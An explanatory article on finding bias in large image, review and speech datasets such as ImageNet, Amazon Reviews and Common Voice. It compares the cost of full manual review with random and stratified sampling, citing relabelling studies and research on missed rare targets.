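# Manual and automated detection of bias in large image, review and speech datasets

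## What data bias is, and how large the datasets are

The datasets used to train machine-learning models for image recognition, text classification and speech recognition now run to millions of items. Data bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and what it should represent. Models tend to learn this bias and sometimes exaggerate it, so anyone who builds or audits a model has reason to look for it in the data first. In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) wrote that manual inspection of ImageNet (over 14 million photographs), Amazon Reviews (over 82 million product reviews) or Common Voice (over 1,000 hours of recorded speech) "may not be feasible". They nonetheless concluded that manual annotation and inspection was "the only available option".

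Between these two statements, the survey describes several partly automated methods, so an auditor has more options than the statements suggest if taken literally. One method, SpRAy, takes heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced a trained model and clusters them across a whole dataset to reveal recurring patterns. A person still has to review the clusters, though, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski found heatmaps hard to interpret without the original images beside them. They also noted the lack of any guideline or widely used algorithm for finding bias. This suggests that in 2023 software could reduce the amount of data a person had to inspect but could not yet replace human inspection. Whether that still holds depends on what the auditor is looking for and how much data there is.

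### Bias as systematic error

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski use "bias" in an older sense from research methodology, to mean systematic error. Collecting more data reduces random error, which makes an estimate less precise, but more data of the same kind doesn't reduce systematic error, which makes the estimate wrong. In everyday speech "bias" means prejudice, and much of the machine-learning literature uses it for unfairness between groups.

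A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much for large datasets. Suppose someone uses a dataset of *n* independently collected items to estimate a share *p* in the world, while the process that supplied the items produces that share at a rate *q*. The expected squared error of the estimate is

(*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*.

The second term is random error. With 14 million items, its square root is at most about 0.013 percentage points, which is negligible. The first term is the bias, which does not depend on *n*, so at this scale nearly all the error that matters is systematic.

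The formula also defines bias relative to a reference point, the *p* that the data should match. Some medical researchers speak of "desirable" biases, such as taking account of sex differences in a diagnosis. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski rejected the phrase, arguing that a real and well-studied difference between populations is a characteristic of those populations, however unfair it may be, so a dataset that records it correctly contains no error. The reference point can depend on how the dataset is used. The best-known subset of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, of which 90 are breeds of dog. That many breeds suited its makers, who wanted to test fine distinctions, but it is far too many for someone who treats the subset as a sample of what a camera would record in the world.

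### Skewed collections and wrong labels

Representation bias means that some groups, places or conditions appear too rarely or too often in a dataset. For example, the website and app of OpenLitterMap, a collection of litter photographs taken by volunteers, were at first available only in English, so most contributors came from the United Kingdom. A careless analyst could conclude from the photographs that Britain has more litter than India. Product reviews have a similar weakness, since buyers choose whether to write one, and the indifferent majority may not do so. For speech, the datasheet that Common Voice (2026) published for its English recordings lists the source of 92.9% of the sentences as "wiki". Volunteers therefore read aloud sentences that few people would say to their phones, such as "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney."

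A spurious association is a feature that often appears with a label in the dataset but does not define it, like the beach behind a sea turtle. In ImageNet, the distribution of players' skin colour differs between sports. Stock and colleagues, whose work the survey summarises, found that a model for recognising basketball, ping-pong and volleyball players attended more to skin colour than to the ball, the shirt or the background. Two hypothetical examples show how spurious associations could also arise in reviews and speech. If one brand of kettle had a bad production run, most reviews that name the brand would carry one star, although naming a brand expresses no opinion. If most speakers with a certain accent recorded through cheap headsets, hiss would be associated with that accent.

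Both of these are properties of the collection as a whole. The label "basketball" is correct for a photograph of a Black basketball player, and for every other photograph in the category. The association arises because the feature is more common among items with the label than among items without it. An inspector who checks each label separately could therefore approve all 14 million items and miss the problem. A model can make such a skew worse. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski give the example of a dataset in which 70% of the animals on grass are dogs. After training, the classifier labels 85% of them as dogs because it has learned to use grass as evidence of a dog.

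The feature that causes bias is sometimes hard to see. The survey describes a study by Bobowicz and colleagues, who got suspiciously good results in detecting breast cancer from mammograms and re-examined the data. They found that some images, all from cancer patients, had bright pixels near the edges, caused by a misaligned part of the X-ray machine. The artifact had raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Radiologists often overlook such marks because they are irrelevant to diagnosis, so expert inspection could easily have missed them in every image.

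Label errors are different because the individual item is wrong. For example, one ImageNet photograph of a baboon is labelled "siamang", a kind of gibbon. A single error like this is noise, but errors become a bias when they follow a pattern, for instance if baboons were labelled as siamangs much more often than the reverse. Such patterns often come from annotators' habits. When annotators punctuate transcribed speech, some prefer long, complex sentences and others prefer short ones, even under the same guidelines, so the "correct" punctuation depends partly on the annotator.

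In review datasets, the label is usually the star rating, which researchers treat as the buyer's opinion of the product. A one-star rating given because the parcel came late is a wrong label in that sense, and such errors would be concentrated among goods that ship slowly. Speech data has a reported case, though the evidence is thin. In *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset*, a thread on the Common Voice forum, a contributor complained that a great many clips in the English part of Spontaneous Speech, a sister collection of unscripted talk, were in other languages. These errors all label other languages as English. The contributor gave no count, but Common Voice had held the English set back from its December 2025 release because of unspecified "quality issues".

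### Observing and intervening

An observational method draws conclusions from the data as they are, for example by reading reviews, counting accents or measuring how often grass appears behind dogs. An interventional method changes something and measures the effect. An experimenter might alter only the skin tone in a portrait and check whether a model's prediction changes. Observation is the natural way to study a dataset, because an intervention needs a model whose output can change. The weakness of observation is confounding, where a third factor produces the association. Coffee drinkers once appeared to have more heart disease because more of them smoked. Confounding is often tolerable in a dataset audit, because the auditor may only need to know that hiss is associated with an accent, whatever the cause. It matters when someone claims that a model relies on the hiss. Interventions also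 have limits. Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed using generative models to edit gender and skin tone in images, but such models are hard to control, and they acknowledged that an edit may change other things along with its target.

### How the three datasets came about

The survey's three figures refer to datasets that exist in several versions, and the choice of version can change the size of an audit by a factor of up to about ten.

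| Dataset and version | Size |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, full (2011) | 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images in 1,000 categories |
| Amazon Reviews 2014, without duplicates | 82.8 million reviews |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 571.5 million reviews |
| Common Voice, release 14 (2023) | 28,117 hours in 112 languages |
| Common Voice, release 24 (December 2025) | 38,932 hours in 289 languages |

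The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet in 2006. Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and collected candidate pictures by entering the category names, in several languages, into image search engines. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, filtered more than 160 million candidates.

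People looked at every one of the 14 million images, most likely three times, which casts doubt on the idea that nobody can inspect that many by hand. But they were asked only whether each picture showed the object named, not about skin colour or backgrounds. The team had also wanted a balanced dataset with 10,000 images in each category, but some categories ended up with fewer than ten and others with thousands. In 2021 the maintainers removed 2,702 categories of people, many of which were offensive or impossible to judge from a picture, so the current download has somewhat fewer than 14 million images.

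In most research, "ImageNet" refers to ImageNet-1k, the subset used for an annual recognition contest from 2010 to 2017. Its training set is about an eleventh of the full collection. Researchers compare their models on its 50,000 validation images, which are less than half a percent of the full collection. A small team could plausibly look through those images.

Amazon Reviews comes from Julian McAuley's research group, now at the University of California, San Diego, which gathered the reviews from Amazon's public product pages. Each record holds the text, the star rating and details of the product. The customers' star ratings serve as the labels, so nobody labelled the reviews separately. The survey's figure of "over 82 million" matches the 2014 release after the group removed duplicates from 142.8 million reviews. Many of the duplicates arose because Amazon shows the same reviews under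 near-identical products, such as the DVD and the video cassette of one film. Keeping them would have meant counting some opinions several times, which is a form of representation bias. The 2023 release, with reviews from May 1996 to September 2023, is about seven times the size the survey gives.

Common Voice is a project of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text. According to Common Voice, each sentence must be in the public domain and shorter than 15 words, and two reviewers must accept it. The English part of release 25, from March 2026, had 2,574,404 clips averaging about five seconds. Listeners had approved 73% of them and rejected 12%, and the rest had no verdict yet.

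Common Voice also has a narrow human check on individual items, in which listeners judge whether the voice matches the text. A synthetic voice that reads the sentence correctly can pass, even though the collection is meant for human speech. In *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, Libra informally checked 100 to 200 Russian clips and judged 40 to 50% of them to be synthetic. This was one volunteer judging by ear whichever clips the website played, so the result can't be used to estimate the synthetic share of the whole Russian set. Common Voice replied that listeners should vote against such clips, which asks them to check for more than a match between voice and text.

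The survey's figure of "over 1,000 hours" was true but far too low when it appeared. It would also have made a weak case for infeasibility, since one person could listen to 1,000 hours in little more than half a working year. *Dataset Changes*, Common Voice's log of releases, lists 4,257 hours for January 2020. By mid-2023, Common Voice had validated 18,651 hours of release 14. Release 24 had 25,886 validated hours, according to Common Voice's *Release live* (2025), so about a third of the collection still lacked an approving vote. Release 26 added another 598 hours in June 2026, according to the *Release live* announcement for that version.

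The mix of languages has also changed as the collection has grown. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) found that recordings in Pashto, a language with more than 60 million speakers, grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in release 24. Pashto accounts for about a quarter of the hours Common Voice gained between releases 14 and 24. In release 25, Catalan, with roughly ten million speakers, had 3,890.81 hours, more than the 3,765.76 hours of English (Common Voice, 2026). A language's hours depend at least as much on how active its volunteer campaigns are as on how many speakers it has. Because the contents change as volunteers add recordings, an audit of one release can be out of date by the next.

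## Checking every item by hand

The work of checking every item by hand depends mainly on how long each item takes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports two very different speeds for images. The researchers and an experienced data labeller reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, choosing between each picture's official label and a rival label proposed by a model, and looking up any category they did not know. They took 67 seconds per image on average, of which 54 seconds went on the first judgement and the rest on discussing the 438 images they disagreed about. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk answered the same kind of question in roughly 4.8 seconds, but this figure is less reliable because it is based on an estimate the researchers made to set the workers' pay.

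### What one pass costs

Checking 14 million images at 67 seconds each would take about 260,000 hours, or 145 person-years if one person works 1,800 hours a year. At the crowd workers' pace, it would take only 10 person-years.

| Dataset | Size | Time per item | Person-years for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, full | 14 million images | 4.8 seconds (crowd) | 10 |
| ImageNet, full | 14 million images | 67 seconds (expert) | 145 |
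| ImageNet-1k, validation images | 50,000 images | 67 seconds (expert) | 0.5 |
| Common Voice English, release 25 | 3,766 hours | length of the clip | 2.1 |
| Common Voice, all languages, release 24 | 38,932 hours | length of the clip | 21.6 |
| Amazon Reviews 2014 | 82 million reviews | 20 seconds (assumed) | 253 |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 571.5 million reviews | 20 seconds (assumed) | 1,764 |

The speech figures assume that a listener hears each clip once, at normal speed, and decides instantly. The 20 seconds per product review is a guess. At 10 seconds each, the reviews would take half as long to check, but still far longer than quick checks of the images or one hearing of the speech.

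These figures also assume that one person looks at each item once, which is less checking than most researchers would accept. Northcutt and colleagues showed each doubtful item to five crowd workers, and five looks at 14 million images would take about 52 person-years. The 67-second figure also seems to count only one reviewer's time, although at least two experts saw each image, so the actual labour may have been about double. Northcutt and colleagues spent $1,623.29 on having crowd workers check 15,620 items from ten datasets, or about ten cents per item. At that rate, checking all of ImageNet would cost around $1.5 million. Few university groups could afford that, but a company that trains large models could.

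The survey therefore overstates the difficulty of checking every item by hand when an auditor has one simple question and can settle its wording in advance. Crowd workers checked ImageNet's images in this way. Checking speech this way is also manageable, at least one language at a time.

An audit for bias usually involves many questions, though. Answering ten questions separately for each ImageNet picture would take about 104 person-years at the crowd workers' pace. Answering them together would save some time, since the picture is already on the screen, but nobody can judge skin tone, lighting, background and country in 4.8 seconds. If the auditor changes the definition of "outdoors" halfway through, reviewers have to look at the first half again. The most thorough recent attempt to relabel part of ImageNet suggests that careful planning doesn't prevent this problem.

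### Relabelling 50,000 photographs

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe how their group in Prague relabelled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k to create ReImageNet. One pass through these images would take half a person-year at the expert pace above, but the work was considerably harder than the group had expected.

The researchers recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including dog and car enthusiasts. Since nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, the researchers divided them into 97 groups of related categories, with a median of seven per group. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote down what each category actually contained, which often differed from what its name suggested. "Ear, spike, capitulum" should mean the spikes of cereal plants, but most of the pictures show corn.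 "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

The annotators then went through the images one by one, drawing a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. They could see suggestions from two models and look up species on iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs of wildlife. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

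The comparisons and the annotators' questions kept turning up cases that Volkov and colleagues' guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. The researchers had assumed that earlier studies of ImageNet's faults would let them write reliable guidelines before the work began. They added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects identifiable only by reading text in the picture.

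The researchers also had to change the rule on which objects to label. At first, annotators had to label everything they could find, including objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. The labels therefore depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers narrowed the task to objects that stand out on first viewing, but annotators had already labelled many images under the old rule. When the paper appeared, the annotators were going through the images again, using the final guidelines and suggestions from stronger models. In an earlier test, annotators had accepted about half of a model's objections to their labels.

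About 12% of the labels that had passed the original check were wrong, 33.3% of the images contained objects from more than one category, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The 12% appears to include the 3.8%, since 1,886 images had no valid category and 4,150 had a valid category other than the official one, which together make 12.1% of the set.

The 33.3% is less certain than it looks, because earlier relabelling projects found between 11.0% and 21.6%, using other instructions and sometimes only part of the images. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the early phase, when annotators labelled everything they could find. Even a complete inspection by trained people therefore gives a number that depends on the instructions, so an auditor comparing two datasets needs to have both inspected under the same instructions.

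### Voting on speech clips

Common Voice relies on volunteers, which removes the wage bill but leaves the project dependent on how many people feel like listening. According to Rahman and ur Rehman (2026), in *Pashto Common Voice*, a clip becomes valid when two listeners approve it, and two votes against it reject it. This works like a best-of-three vote. If each listener independently misses a faulty clip with probability *m*, the clip passes with probability

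3*m*² − 2*m*³.

If three listeners each miss 10% of faulty clips, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. If they each miss 30%, the vote misses 21.6%, so voting removes a larger share of misses when the listeners are already accurate. These figures assume that listeners make mistakes independently, which may not be true for synthetic voices, since the same clips can fool every listener.

Recordings also arrive faster than volunteers check them. According to Common Voice, about 25% of the scripted recordings and 40% of the spontaneous ones still needed validation in June 2026. Listening twice to a quarter of the roughly 39,500 hours of scripted speech would take about 11 person-years. The backlog varies by language. Rahman and ur Rehman found that 39.2% of Pashto clips had no verdict in release 23, compared with 14.9% of English clips in release 25, and attributed this to a shortage of reviewers.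 The Pashto figure predates the surge in Pashto recordings in the following release.

The uneven backlog can itself introduce a bias. Training a model only on validated clips is sensible, but it reduces the share of data from languages whose speakers record many clips and review few. Reviewers also check only one thing about each clip. Finding out whether a clip contains background noise, or which accent the speaker has, would require another round of listening.

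### What the question hides

Even when people look at every item, the wording of the question limits what they can find. ImageNet's workers checked pictures against one category name at a time and didn't know what the other categories were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) repeated this task on 10,000 validation images, but asked about each of about 14 possible labels per image separately. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

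Annotators accepted several labels for some ImageNet pictures that contained several objects, but they also accepted several, sometimes as many as ten, for pictures in which they saw only one object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a person who is looking at a small wiry dog and reads "Norfolk terrier" has little reason to say no. When Tsipras and colleagues showed the candidate labels side by side and asked for the main object, annotators chose far fewer. In doubtful cases, the official label therefore depends largely on which search term fetched the picture, and the approval of ImageNet's workers added little.

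People also tend to answer "yes". In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) blame this tendency for some of the pictures in categories that no photograph can really show, such as "Bahamian". A search for that word returns people in traditional costume, and workers confirm that they look Bahamian. Each answer seems reasonable, but together they fill the category with stereotyped pictures.

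Giving reviewers more choices helps, but the choices can still influence their answers. Northcutt and colleagues let reviewers pick the official label, a model's alternative, both or neither. On the same 934 images, the experts settled on "neither" for 99, while a majority of crowd workers chose it for only 53. One picture officially labeled "tick" shows a camel spider. The crowd workers chose the model's alternative, "scorpion", which is also wrong.

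### Rare targets

Many audits look for things that appear in fewer than one item in a hundred, such as slurs in product reviews or pornography among holiday photographs. Psychologists have studied this kind of search for two decades because airport screeners and radiologists do it for a living. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in artificial baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

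Later figures are no better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more for untrained people searching for targets present in at most 10% of trials. It also cites rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. The screeners' figure comes from work outside the laboratory, where rarity is probably only one of several causes of misses.

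The usual explanation for the low-prevalence effect is that people who seldom find anything become more reluctant to say that they have, and give up each search sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes how much this depends on feedback. A searcher who hears "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times learns to expect nothing. In several experiments without feedback, the effect shrank or disappeared. In some sorting tasks it reversed, and people began to include borderline examples of a category as clear ones became rare.

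Dataset reviewers rarely learn whether an individual answer was right, so they may miss fewer rare items than the baggage experiments suggest, but their idea of what counts as offensive may broaden over a long job. An auditor would then find more offensive items in the last million than in the first, even if the data had not changed.

People can still miss items when they work without feedback, however. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed the answers of 60 people who each searched for a coloured T among L shapes in 1,420 trials, without feedback. Those whose displays contained a target in 10% of trials missed a larger share of targets than those whose displays contained one in half. The researchers interrupted a quarter of the trials to ask whether people had been thinking about something else, and in most of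 their analyses these lapses accounted for most of the difference. People who spend a week checking holiday photographs probably don't concentrate any better.

None of these experiments tested people reviewing a machine-learning dataset, so their miss rates are only a rough guide for auditors. If one ImageNet picture in a thousand were offensive, there would be 14,000 of them, and a reviewer who missed 30% would leave 4,200 in the dataset.

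The obvious remedies for missed targets have worked poorly. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that mixing test cases with known answers into the real ones did no better than adding a second reader.

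### Shared gaps and missing tallies

More reviewers help if they make different mistakes, but reviewers with similar knowledge often make the same ones. The seven annotators of ReImageNet came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misjudged things outside their experience, such as the abaya, a robe that many Muslim women wear. The annotators read about such things online, but they may still have missed details that someone who grew up with them would notice. Majority voting reduces random error but leaves this bias, because annotators with the same gap in knowledge will agree on the same mistake.

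Expert knowledge can be hard to replace by adding more annotators. One validation image was labeled "Saharan horned viper", but it showed a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Ten more non-experts would probably have approved the viper label.

Spurious associations are even harder to find by hand, because no single picture shows one. Suppose a category has 1,300 photographs and 12% of them contain snow, compared with 8% in the rest of the dataset. A reviewer working through the category at the crowd pace would see 156 snowy pictures instead of 104, spread over nearly two hours. They would notice the difference only if they already suspected snow and were counting it. With 1,000 categories, there are also 499,500 pairs that might appear together more often than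 they should. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs that regularly appear in the same picture, but only after annotators had recorded all the main objects in each image so that a computer could count the pairs.

Their study also suggests that people miss some cues altogether. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one category, and in 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the officially labelled one. One example is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet usually worn with a military uniform. Trained models still predicted the official label for such pictures much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the models must use features that people do not consider important. More careful review will not reveal such cues, because reviewers have no reason to notice them.

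### Judging categories before images

Manual review takes much less work when one decision covers many items. Yang and colleagues audited the full ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people, which contained nearly 1.2 million images, and started with the category names. Twelve graduate students marked a category as unsafe if its name was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or could offend if applied to the wrong person, as with religion or sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 categories, which contained 600,040 images.

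Even at a minute per name, one student could review the whole list in 47 hours, while reviewing all the images at the expert pace would take 12 person-years. The faster review can miss offensive names, because twelve students in one university department share gaps in their knowledge and what counts as offensive changes over time. The researchers called their results preliminary and planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report further names, which is feasible for a list of a few thousand.

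A safe name can still be hard to picture, which makes it a poor image label. Yang and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the remaining 1,239 names called up a mental image. "Skier" scored 4.5 and "hobbyist" 1.2. Only 158 names scored 4 or higher, the researchers' threshold for a visual category. In 2021 the maintainers removed 2,702 categories, slightly more than the 2,674 that had failed one of the two tests.

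Some ratings were odd. "Sister" scored 4.6, presumably because the workers thought of a particular sister, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a sister from any other woman. "Peasant" scored 3.4, but "cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored only 1.7, most likely because the workers did not know it.

Reading names also doesn't show which pictures a category contains. "Mother" passed both tests, but its pictures mostly show women holding children, because a search engine rarely returns mothers doing anything else. To find problems like this, someone has to look at the images, and the two tests had already reduced their number by 89%, to 133,697. Yang and colleagues had at least two crowd workers per image record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in it. They had tried using software to find the people first, but gave this up because a face detector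 that works better for some groups than for others would distort the measured share of each group.

### Material that people should not or may not view

Some datasets contain images that do harm when people look at them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images by automatically searching for nouns from WordNet, which yielded 79.3 million images of 32 by 32 pixels. They permanently withdrew the dataset in 2020. Birhane (2021) attributes the decision to an audit that forms part of the thesis *Automating Ambiguity*. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, the dataset included nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, labels such as "rape suspect", and photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent. Every reviewer who opens one of those photographs repeats the intrusion.

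The dataset's creators said that it was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to check. They wrote that manual inspection, "even if feasible, will not guarantee" the removal of every offensive image (statement reproduced in The Next Web, 2020). Looking at each picture once at the crowd pace would have taken about 59 person-years, so size was a serious obstacle. The experiments on rare targets support the creators' claim that inspection could still miss offensive images.

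The argument about small pictures is weaker. *80 Million Tiny Images*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reported that people's scene recognition is only 7% lower with colour pictures of this size than at full resolution. An assault is harder to recognise than a beach, but reviewers could still have recognised some of the content. The creators could also have found the slurs by reading the list of category names, as Yang and colleagues did for ImageNet. Antonio Torralba, one of the creators, said that they clearly should have screened the images by hand, according to Futurism.

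Reviewers cannot legally check some material by hand. LAION-5B is a public index of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in many countries, so an auditor who downloads a dataset to inspect it may unknowingly commit a crime. The Stanford investigators therefore used software to compare digital fingerprints of suspect files with those of known abuse images, and left confirmation to child-protection organisations legally authorised to view such material. Fingerprints can match only images that have already been identified, so the investigators also used classifiers to look for new ones.

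## Checking a random sample by hand

An auditor who wants to know how common something is doesn't have to look at every item. If someone checks *n* items chosen at random and finds that a share *p* of them has some property, the share in the whole dataset probably differs from *p* by no more than

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 300 photographs in a random sample of 1,000 show an outdoor scene, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so the outdoor share of the whole dataset is probably between 27.2% and 32.8%. "Probably" here means that ranges calculated this way contain the true share about 95% of the time.

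The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this formula. Strictly, the auditor should multiply the margin by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the number of items in the dataset, because the items already checked are no longer uncertain. For a sample of 1,000, this factor is 0.99 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 0.99996 for the full 14 million, so the sample is almost as precise for the full dataset as for the validation set. At the expert pace, checking the sample takes 19 hours, while checking all 14 million images would take 145 person-years.

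The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 1.4 points takes four times as many images, or 4,000. A margin of one point takes about 8,100 images, or 150 hours of expert time.

The formula also assumes that every item had the same chance of selection, which isn't true of the first thousand files in a folder. It covers only random error, not reviewers' mistakes. If 30% of the images show outdoor scenes and reviewers overlook 30% of those, they will report about 21%, give or take 2.5 points, which is well below the true figure. A small sample leaves time to reduce such mistakes, since five experts could each judge all 1,000 images in 93 hours of combined work. For a question about a common property, a careful sample can be more accurate than a hasty inspection of everything.

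### Rare cases

Sampling works much less well for rare things. If a share *p* of the dataset has some property, the probability that *n* random items all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this probability must fall to 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

A single case shows that a problem exists but gives little information about how common it is. When cases are rare and a random sample contains *k* of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* of the estimated share. Estimating the share to within a fifth of its value therefore requires finding about 96 cases.

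| True share | Items for a 95% chance of one case | Time at 4.8 seconds each | Items to estimate the share within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 24 minutes | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 hours | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 40 hours | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 400 hours | 9.6 million |

A problem that affects one image in 100,000 would affect 140 images in the full ImageNet. An auditor would have to check 300,000 images to be fairly sure of finding at least one of them, and most of the dataset to estimate their number well.

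The same equation applies when a sample contains no cases. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) for 95% confidence. The usual approximation, 3/*n*, is called the rule of three. With seven items, the rule gives 43% and the exact formula 35%, but with 100 items they nearly agree, at 3% and 2.95%.

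Carter and Woolson warned against inferring that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small drug trial came to harm. The warning also applies to datasets. If 1,000 random ImageNet pictures contain nothing offensive, up to 0.3% of the collection, or 42,000 images, could still be offensive. If reviewers miss 30% of offensive images, a rate like that in the baggage-scan experiment, the limit rises to 3/(0.7*n*), or about 60,000 images.

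*Missing data as data* applies the rule of three to big data, where *n* can be so large that having no reported cases is fairly strong evidence that cases are at least rare. This works only if *n* counts items that someone has checked for the relevant property. People confirmed that 14 million ImageNet pictures show the right object, but this sets no upper limit on how many are offensive, because nobody asked them to check for that.

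The rule also applies to parts of a sample. Drug-safety specialists use it to set limits for particular age groups or for each sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If an auditor finds no cases of a certain fault in 1,000 pictures, and only 60 of them show people with dark skin, the upper limit on the fault's rate is 0.3% for the whole dataset but 5% for pictures of dark-skinned people. A sample with no faults is therefore weaker evidence about the groups that representation bias leaves with few pictures.

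### A sample from every class

A simple random sample can also contain few or no examples from small classes. Categories in the full ImageNet differ so much in size that a sample of 100,000 images would contain dozens from some and none from others. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a separate random sample from each class.

For ImageNet-1k, an auditor might check 100 images from each of the 1,000 classes, which takes about 133 hours at the crowd pace. If 30% of the images in a class are outdoor scenes, the margin of error for that class is 9 points. For the whole dataset, the margin is at most about 0.3 points, provided the auditor weights each class by its share of the dataset. Otherwise, equal sampling would give small classes too much influence.

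Estimating 1,000 classes separately also produces false alarms. About 50 of the 95% ranges will miss the true figure by chance, and these are likely to include the ranges for some of the classes that look most unusual. The simplest remedy is to draw a second sample from the suspicious classes. The auditor could instead widen every range so that all 1,000 probably contain their true figures, but the margin for each class would then grow from 9 to about 19 points.

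Yang and colleagues studied the people in ImageNet using a stratified sample of 100 random images from each of 139 categories, which involved 109,545 judgments. On average, 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin, compared with 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player". The figure for "first lady" was 51.9% because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama. With 100 images per category, the margins of error for rappers and basketball players are about 9 percentage points each, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two categories.

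Comparing groups *within* a category is much harder. A typical category in this study had about six sampled images of dark-skinned people and 94 others. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the two groups appear outdoors equally often. The margin for a difference between two shares is

1.96 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where the subscripts refer to the two groups. If both shares are around 30%, the margin is 38 points, and only an enormous difference would show up. Reducing it to 10 points would take nearly 1,400 images from the category, which is more than the average class in ImageNet-1k contains.

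*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for someone collecting data. If pregnant people make up 5% of the patients a medical model will serve, even perfect random sampling gives the model few of them to learn from. The collector can deliberately recruit more pregnant patients, but an auditor can take more images of a small group only if something already identifies its members.

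### Clips from the same speaker

The formulas so far treat each item as a separate piece of evidence. That is wrong when items come in clusters, such as the clips recorded by one speaker, the photographs from one wedding or the reviews of one kettle. If each cluster in the sample contributes *m* items, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

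Here *ρ* measures how alike two items from the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than two items picked at random from the dataset, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

A speaker's declared gender is nearly constant from clip to clip, so *ρ* is close to 1. With 20 clips per speaker, the design effect is about 20, and each speaker's clips count as roughly one observation. An auditor who listens to 1,000 clips from 50 speakers therefore has only about 50 independent observations of gender. At a share of 30%, the margin of error is 12.7 points, whereas the simple formula gives 2.8. Background hiss varies more, since people sometimes change rooms or microphones. If *ρ* were 0.5 for hiss, the 1,000 clips would count as about 95 independent ones.

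To avoid checking many clips from the same person, an auditor can sample speakers first and then take one or two clips from each. Drawing clips at random from all 2.57 million in the English part of Common Voice would also work, because few of them would share a speaker. Repeated speakers become a problem when the auditor downloads one batch of files or treats the whole dataset as a sample of English speakers. In the second case, the millions of clips may come from far fewer people. Similarly, FERET, an older collection of face photographs, has 14,126 images, taken from various angles, of only 1,199 people.

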